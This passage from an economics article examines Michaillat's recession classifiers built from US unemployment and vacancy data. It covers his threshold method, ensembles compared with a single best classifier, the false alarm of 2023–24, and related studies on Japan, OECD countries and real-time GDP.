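Real models are often overconfident, in which case a pooled forecast's caution can be an advantage. In the COVID-19 comparison, the median model's 95% ranges contained only 78% of outcomes, while the ensemble's contained 90%. The averaging method also matters. If one model gives a range of 100 to 200 deaths and another gives 300 to 400, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 200 to 300. Averaging their probabilities instead would spread the forecast over both original ranges. The Hub averaged the ends of the ranges,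 and later took their median, so its results do not show how well averaging probabilities would have done.

A forecaster who only needs an alarm can set the threshold using past values of the average, which accounts for the average being too moderate. One who needs a probability can compare past averages with outcomes and make the forecasts more extreme to match. But with few events, it is hard to know how much to adjust them. If the two models that give 40% use the same evidence, 40% is the right answer, and raising it to 80% would double the stated risk without any further evidence.

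## Ensembles against single classifiers in detecting US recessions

Michaillat's search for the best US recession rule allows a direct comparison between a single classifier and an ensemble, because all his classifiers use the same two series, unemployment and job vacancies, and are applied to the same recessions. In 2025 his ensemble indicated that a recession had probably begun, but in October 2026 his preferred single classifier put the probability at 0%.

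### How two series become 95,832 indicators

The Sahm and Michaillat-Saez rules both use a three-month average and look back 12 months, but nobody has shown that these settings are the best. Michaillat therefore tries every combination of the settings below.

| Step | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | simple averages of 1 to 12 months; exponential smoothing with *a* from 0.1 to 1 | 22 |
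| Look-back | distance from the lowest unemployment or highest vacancies of the past 1 to 18 months | 18 |
| Scaling | from percentage changes to level changes | 11 |
| Combination | 11 weighted averages of unemployment and vacancies; 11 mixtures of the lower and the higher indicator | 22 |

22 × 18 × 11 × 22 = 95,832

He calls the mixtures "min-max", but they have nothing to do with min-max normalisation.

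Some of the 95,832 indicators are duplicates, because a one-month average and exponential smoothing with *a* = 1 both leave the data unsmoothed, and equal weights give the same result in both kinds of combination. Without the duplicates, there are 21 × 18 × 11 × 21 = 87,318 indicators.

The scaling step deals with a question that the older rules settle by assumption: whether a rise in unemployment from 4% to 5% is as bad a sign as a rise from 8% to 9%. Both are one percentage point, but the first is a 25% increase and the second only 12.5%. If *u* is the smoothed unemployment rate and *m* is its recent low, the indicator is

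change = (*u*^*γ* − *m*^*γ*) ÷ *γ*

When *γ* = 1, this is the change in level. As *γ* approaches 0, it becomes the logarithm of *u* ÷ *m*, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small.

| *γ* | From 4% to 5% | From 8% to 9% | First ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 1.9 |

Percentage scaling makes a rule more sensitive when unemployment is low. The US evidence doesn't clearly favour either percentage or level changes. The classifier that Michaillat's algorithm selects on data up to 1977 uses *γ* = 0.3, while the ones it selects from 1995 onwards use level changes.

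### Two thresholds and a probability

For each indicator, Michaillat tries 10,000 evenly spaced thresholds and keeps those that give exactly 15 alarms between April 1929 and December 2025, matching the number of recessions the NBER dates in that period. After an alarm, the indicator must return to zero before it can give another. Otherwise, an indicator that hovered around the threshold at the end of one recession could signal several. The original Michaillat-Saez indicator fails under this condition because it did not return to zero between the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82.

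The thresholds that give 15 alarms form an unbroken range. Crossing the bottom is an early warning, and crossing the top is a final warning. In between, the probability of a recession rises evenly with the signal from 0% to 100%, as in the Michaillat-Saez rule. Here, however, the probability cannot fall until the indicator returns to zero, because a later dip doesn't undo the recession if the signal has already passed the true threshold.

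Suppose the thresholds for the minimum indicator from the running example are 0.25 and 0.50. The signal is 0.26 in month 5, 0.40 in month 6, 0.36 in month 7 and 0.52 in month 8, so the probabilities are 4%, 60%, 60% and 100%. Without the rule that keeps the probability from falling, it would drop to 44% in month 7.

Michaillat calls a classifier perfect if its 15 warnings also match the 15 recessions. The early warning must come after the previous recession ends and before the current one ends. The final warning must come after the current recession starts and before the next one starts. This definition is generous because an early warning could come years before the recession and a final warning could come after it is over.

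Even so, only the 1,028 indicators mentioned earlier qualify. The number has fallen as new episodes entered the data.

| Data up to | Recessions | Perfect classifiers | Share that survived the latest episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 9 | 5,797 | – |
| 1984 | 11 | 1,974 | 34% |
| 1994 | 12 | 1,930 | 98% |
| 2004 | 13 | 1,917 | 99% |
| 2014 | 14 | 1,917 | 100% |
| 2021 | 15 | 1,521 | 79% |
| 2025 | 15 | 1,028 | 68% |

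The last row contains no new recession. The labour market slowdown of 2023–24 eliminated 493 classifiers that had been right about all 15 recessions since 1929. A classifier remained if some pair of thresholds, chosen with hindsight, separated the slowdown from the recessions, so it may still have signalled a recession during the slowdown.

### The ensemble of 2025

In the July 2025 version, Michaillat trained the classifiers on data up to 2021 and counted every successful threshold separately, which gave more than two million perfect classifiers. He measured how early each one detected recessions on average and how much its timing varied. He kept a classifier only if every classifier that beat it on one measure did worse on the other. Seven of the classifiers he kept had timing errors with a standard deviation below three months, and he averaged their probabilities.

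Each of these classifiers had a single threshold, so its probabilities came from its past timing errors. A classifier that had been on time on average gave a recession probability of 50% in the month of its alarm, rising towards 100% over the following months. The ensemble's recession probability for May 2025 was 71%. Michaillat explained in a blog post, *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, that three of the seven classifiers had given an alarm in late 2023 and two more in mid-2024. He concluded that the conditions typical of a recession were already present.

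The 71% was the share of classifiers that had given an alarm, five out of seven. The method treated every alarm as genuine and estimated only whether the recession had started yet, so by May 2025 each of those five classifiers gave a probability close to 100%. An ensemble trained on data up to 1984 gave 83%, which is five out of six. The method could not allow for a false alarm shared by several classifiers. The result also depended heavily on the training period. Ensembles gave 58% when trained on data up to 2004 and 25% when trained on data up to 1964.

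A version from December 2025, *Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, gave 64% for September 2025.

To check that the method was not just fitting noise, Michaillat tested whether the algorithm could detect 15 events unrelated to the economy, the deaths of American first ladies between 1929 and 2021. It failed badly, and the standard deviation of its timing errors exceeded 40 years. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to something real in the labour market, but the test could not show whether they would distinguish a recession from a slowdown that looks like one.

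In the blog post, Michaillat said that if no recession came, he could retrain the algorithm, and we would learn that detecting recessions from labour market data is harder than he had thought. The 2026 version supports this. For the recessions since 1978, the classifier selected before the slowdown entered the training data gave early warnings an average of 0.8 months after the recession began, while the one selected afterwards gives them after 2.2 months.

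### Choosing between one classifier and twenty

The October 2026 version of Michaillat's paper no longer assumes that an ensemble is best. It compares 34 ways of selecting classifiers, based on four qualities measured on past data:

- earliness, the average timing of the early warning
- finality, the average timing of the final warning
- accuracy, how little the timing of the early warning varies
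- robustness, the width of the range between the two thresholds, relative to the indicator's highest value

For each quality, he selects the best 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 classifiers and averages their probabilities, which gives 28 methods. The other six methods each use a pair of qualities and keep every classifier that no other classifier beats on both.

Each method then undergoes seven tests on later data. Six cover the seven recessions from 1973 to 2020, with 1980 and 1981–82 combined in a single test. The score in these six is the sum of how far the probability falls short of 100% in each recession month. For example, probabilities of 0%, 50% and 100% in a three-month recession give a score of 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 "probability-months". The seventh test covers the slowdown, where any probability above zero is an error, so the score is the sum of the probabilities over the 24 months of 2023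 and 2024. Lower scores are better in every test.

| Classifiers with the highest finality | Average of all seven tests | Average of the six recession tests | Slowdown of 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.71** | **3.17** | 6.96 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 5.86 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 5.30 |
| 10 | 4.21 | 4.14 | 4.63 |
| 20 | 4.12 | 4.09 | **4.33** |

The single classifier that had reached certainty fastest in past recessions had the best average of all 34 methods. In the slowdown, however, the order was nearly reversed, and the pool of twenty did much better than the single classifier. Methods based on accuracy did even better, with scores between 1.06 and 1.71, but were slower to recognise most of the recessions.

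According to Michaillat, averaging helps only when classifiers make different errors. Classifiers built from the same two series tend to make the same errors, so averaging them mostly dilutes the best classifier with worse ones.

That may be true, but these scores cannot show it, because they are proportional to the probabilities. If *P*ₖ is the probability from classifier *k*, then

sum of (1 − average of *P*ₖ) = average over all *k* of [sum of (1 − *P*ₖ)]

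The pool's score is therefore always the average of its members' scores, so it can never be better than the best member's score, however different their errors are. Suppose that in one recession month one classifier gives 100% and another 0%. Their errors are 0 and 1, and the pool's error is 0.5, the same as their average. With squared errors, the pool would score 0.25 and its members would average 0.5. Krogh and Vedelsby proved a benefit in squared error, so the tests don't contradict their result.

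In the recession of 1990–91, the classifier ranked first on past data did better than the average of the next two. It scored 0.25, and they must have averaged 1.66 for the pool of three to score 1.19. In the slowdown it did worse, scoring 6.96 against their average of 5.31. Speed in past recessions was a useful guide to speed in the next one, but the fastest classifier was also more prone to misclassifying a slowdown as a recession.

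Seven tests are too few to settle the ranking. The pool of three is on average 0.12 behind the single classifier, with a standard error of about 0.25 across the tests. Without the 1990–91 recession, the pool of three would be slightly ahead. Another slowdown with the same scores as 2023–24 would also put the pools of three and five ahead of the single classifier.

The single classifier's advantage over the pool of twenty is more consistent, holding in all six recession tests. But those tests count only recession months, so false alarms affect the results only in the slowdown. On this record, the pool of twenty is the better choice for anyone who considers a probability-month of false alarm more than about 2.1 times as harmful as one of delay.

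How the pool is weighted might also matter. Michaillat uses equal weights partly because the indicators are so similar that estimated weights would be unstable. Berge (2013), in *Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators*, found that two methods of learning from past data predicted US turning points better than equally weighted forecasts, even on new data. One weighted models by how well the evidence supported them. The other, called boosting, built a model in small steps, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. However, Berge combined different economic indicators, which provide more distinct information for estimating weights than many versions of the same two series.

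### The record since 1978

The table shows when the classifiers that Michaillat's algorithm selected before each episode gave their warnings.

| Recession began | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | February 1980 | June 1980 | June 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | June 1982 | January 1982 |
| August 1990 | August 1990 | November 1990 | April 1991 |
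| April 2001 | April 2001 | July 2001 | November 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | August 2008 | December 2008 |
| March 2020 | April 2020 | May 2020 | June 2020 |
| No recession | October 2023 | July 2024 | – |

The average lead of 5.2 months over the NBER, mentioned earlier, is for early warnings. Any probability above zero counts as an early warning, including the 7% in February 1980. The final warnings came 1.5 months before the NBER on average, and in the 1981–82 recession the NBER was five months faster.

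In practice, the leads would have been up to a month shorter, because each month's data appear at the start of the next month. The May 2020 figures, which produced the final warning of the pandemic recession, came out in the first week of June, and the NBER made its announcement on 8 June. No one could have run this exact calculation in 1980 either, because the economist Regis Barnichon published the vacancy series for 1951–2000 only in 2010.

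The algorithm selected an ensemble only once, in January 1985, when the pool of five beat the single classifier by 0.02 probability-months on the two tests then available. The ensemble later scored 1.54 in the recession of 1990–91, when the single classifier would have scored 0.25. From 1995 to 2022 the algorithm selected the same single classifier every time, one with heavy smoothing (*a* = 0.2) and a lookback of only two months.

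The slowdown eliminated that classifier. Its replacement is also the minimum of level changes in unemployment and vacancies, but it smooths lightly, with *a* = 0.7, and looks back eight months. Its thresholds are 0.47 and 0.53 percentage points, a gap smaller than the 0.1 points to which the unemployment rate is usually rounded, so the classifier works almost like a yes-or-no rule. In 6 of the 15 recessions, its probability jumps from 0% to 100% in a single month.

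This classifier gives 0% for every month from January to August 2026. It also gives 0% for the slowdown, but only because its lower threshold was raised to fit. On data up to 2021, that threshold was 0.35. The indicator peaked at 0.47 in the slowdown, so the old thresholds would have given a probability of (0.47 − 0.35) ÷ (0.53 − 0.35), or about 67%. The 0% for August 2026 is a test on new data, but it cannot rule out a recession that had just begun, because over 1929–2025 the classifier's early warnings came on average three months after the start.

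### Why the labour market gave a false alarm

Other rules failed in the same episode. Michaillat cites *What We Learned About Recession Indicators, Rules, and Triggers After the Pandemic*, a 2026 review by Demianczuk, Gupta and Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale University. The review covers false signals from the Sahm rule, the Michaillat-Saez rule and rules based on the yield curve. The yield curve inverted in 2022, two years before the Sahm rule gave its signal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025).

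In July 2024, Sahm warned against reading too much into the signal. She said that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were exaggerating the rise in unemployment, and that a recession was not imminent, although the risk had increased (Fortune, 2024). New arrivals who are still looking for work raise the unemployment rate even if no one loses a job. Sahm believes that the economy began to change in deeper ways during the pandemic and has not yet settled (Fortune, 2026).

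Including vacancies did not prevent a false recession signal this time, because vacancies fell while unemployment rose, as they do in a recession. Michaillat points out that the economy was cooling from an unusually hot state. Between 2022 and 2024, vacancies per unemployed worker fell from about two to one, the level he considers full employment. All these labour market rules measure how far conditions have moved from their recent best, so a fall from a boom to normal can look the same as a fall from normal to a slump.

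This explanation accounts for the joint movement of the two series better than immigration alone does. It also suggests a remedy, requiring a weaker labour market than normal before giving an alarm. But a forecaster would be adding that condition after seeing the false alarm, and it could delay warnings of recessions that begin while the labour market is still strong.

The economy did show some weakness during this episode, as industrial production fell from September 2023 to January 2024 and again from June to November 2024. Christina and David Romer, who both sit on the NBER's dating committee, proposed in 2020 that the definition of a recession emphasise a rapidly growing shortfall from normal activity. Michaillat notes that the slowdown would not be a recession under that definition either.

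### Japan and other countries

Other countries provide more recessions to test these rules on. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) applied the Sahm rule to 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. Of 154 alarms, 37% had no recession within 12 months before or after. The best thresholds varied widely, and Japan's was 0.1 percentage points, a fifth of the American one. Because the OECD chose the thresholds to perform well across these countries, new alarms may be less reliable than the old ones.

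*Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* applies Michaillat's 2025 method to the 11 Japanese recessions between 1970 and 2021. The Sahm rule with its American threshold detects only four of them, because Japanese unemployment moves so little. Michaillat's method finds six classifiers that detect all 11 without a false alarm, on average 0.06 months after the recession starts. Japan's official dating institute takes 26.5 months on average to announce a recession, so a reliable rule would be especially useful there.

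The six classifiers are weighted averages, not minimum indicators, and put 80% or 90% of the weight on unemployment. Five of them measure percentage changes or something close to them. The best American settings therefore can't be reused, although the search method can.

The results on later data depend heavily on how much history the algorithm has seen.

| Training data end in | Classifiers in the ensemble | Later recessions | Average delay, months | False positives |
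|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 10 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2004 | 14 | 3 | −3.9 | 1 |
| 1994 | 9 | 5 | 23.1 | 2 |

A negative delay means the alarm came before the recession. Trained on data up to 1994, which include six recessions, the ensemble detected later recessions almost two years late on average. The first row looks much better but is based on a single recession.

Leaving out one ambiguous episode, the recession of 2012 that followed the great earthquake of 2011, lowers the estimated probability of a recession in 2025 from nearly 100% to around 80%. If the institute takes its usual two years or more to decide, nobody will know for some time whether either figure was a false alarm. The American ensemble's performance in 2025 is a reason to be sceptical of both.

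### Would GDP have corrected the mistake?

If classifiers based on the same two series share their errors, the obvious remedy is to add one based on different data. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) uses the first published GDP figures for each quarter, before any revisions. Two classifiers, trained on the 12 US recessions from 1947 to 2021, detect all of them without a false alarm, on average about three months after the start. They give a recession probability of essentially zero for 2022–25, so they avoided the mistake the labour market rules made.

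Averaging their result with the 100% recession probability that Michaillat's single classifier gave for July 2024 would have produced about 50%. That would still have been a warning, but not a declaration that a recession had started.

The GDP classifiers have a weaker record when trained on less history. When Sikand and Zhang ended the training data in 2014, five classifiers detected the 2020 recession with no false alarms. When they ended it in 2004, the only classifier selected gave four false alarms over the next 21 years. A forecaster who had added that classifier to a pool in 2005 would have added new errors as well as new information.

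In the 2025 version of his paper, Michaillat also tried combining unemployment with industrial production. This detected recessions later and less consistently than the combination of unemployment and vacancies. But he selected the classifiers on data that ended in 2021, before the labour market rules gave a shared false alarm that output data might have corrected.
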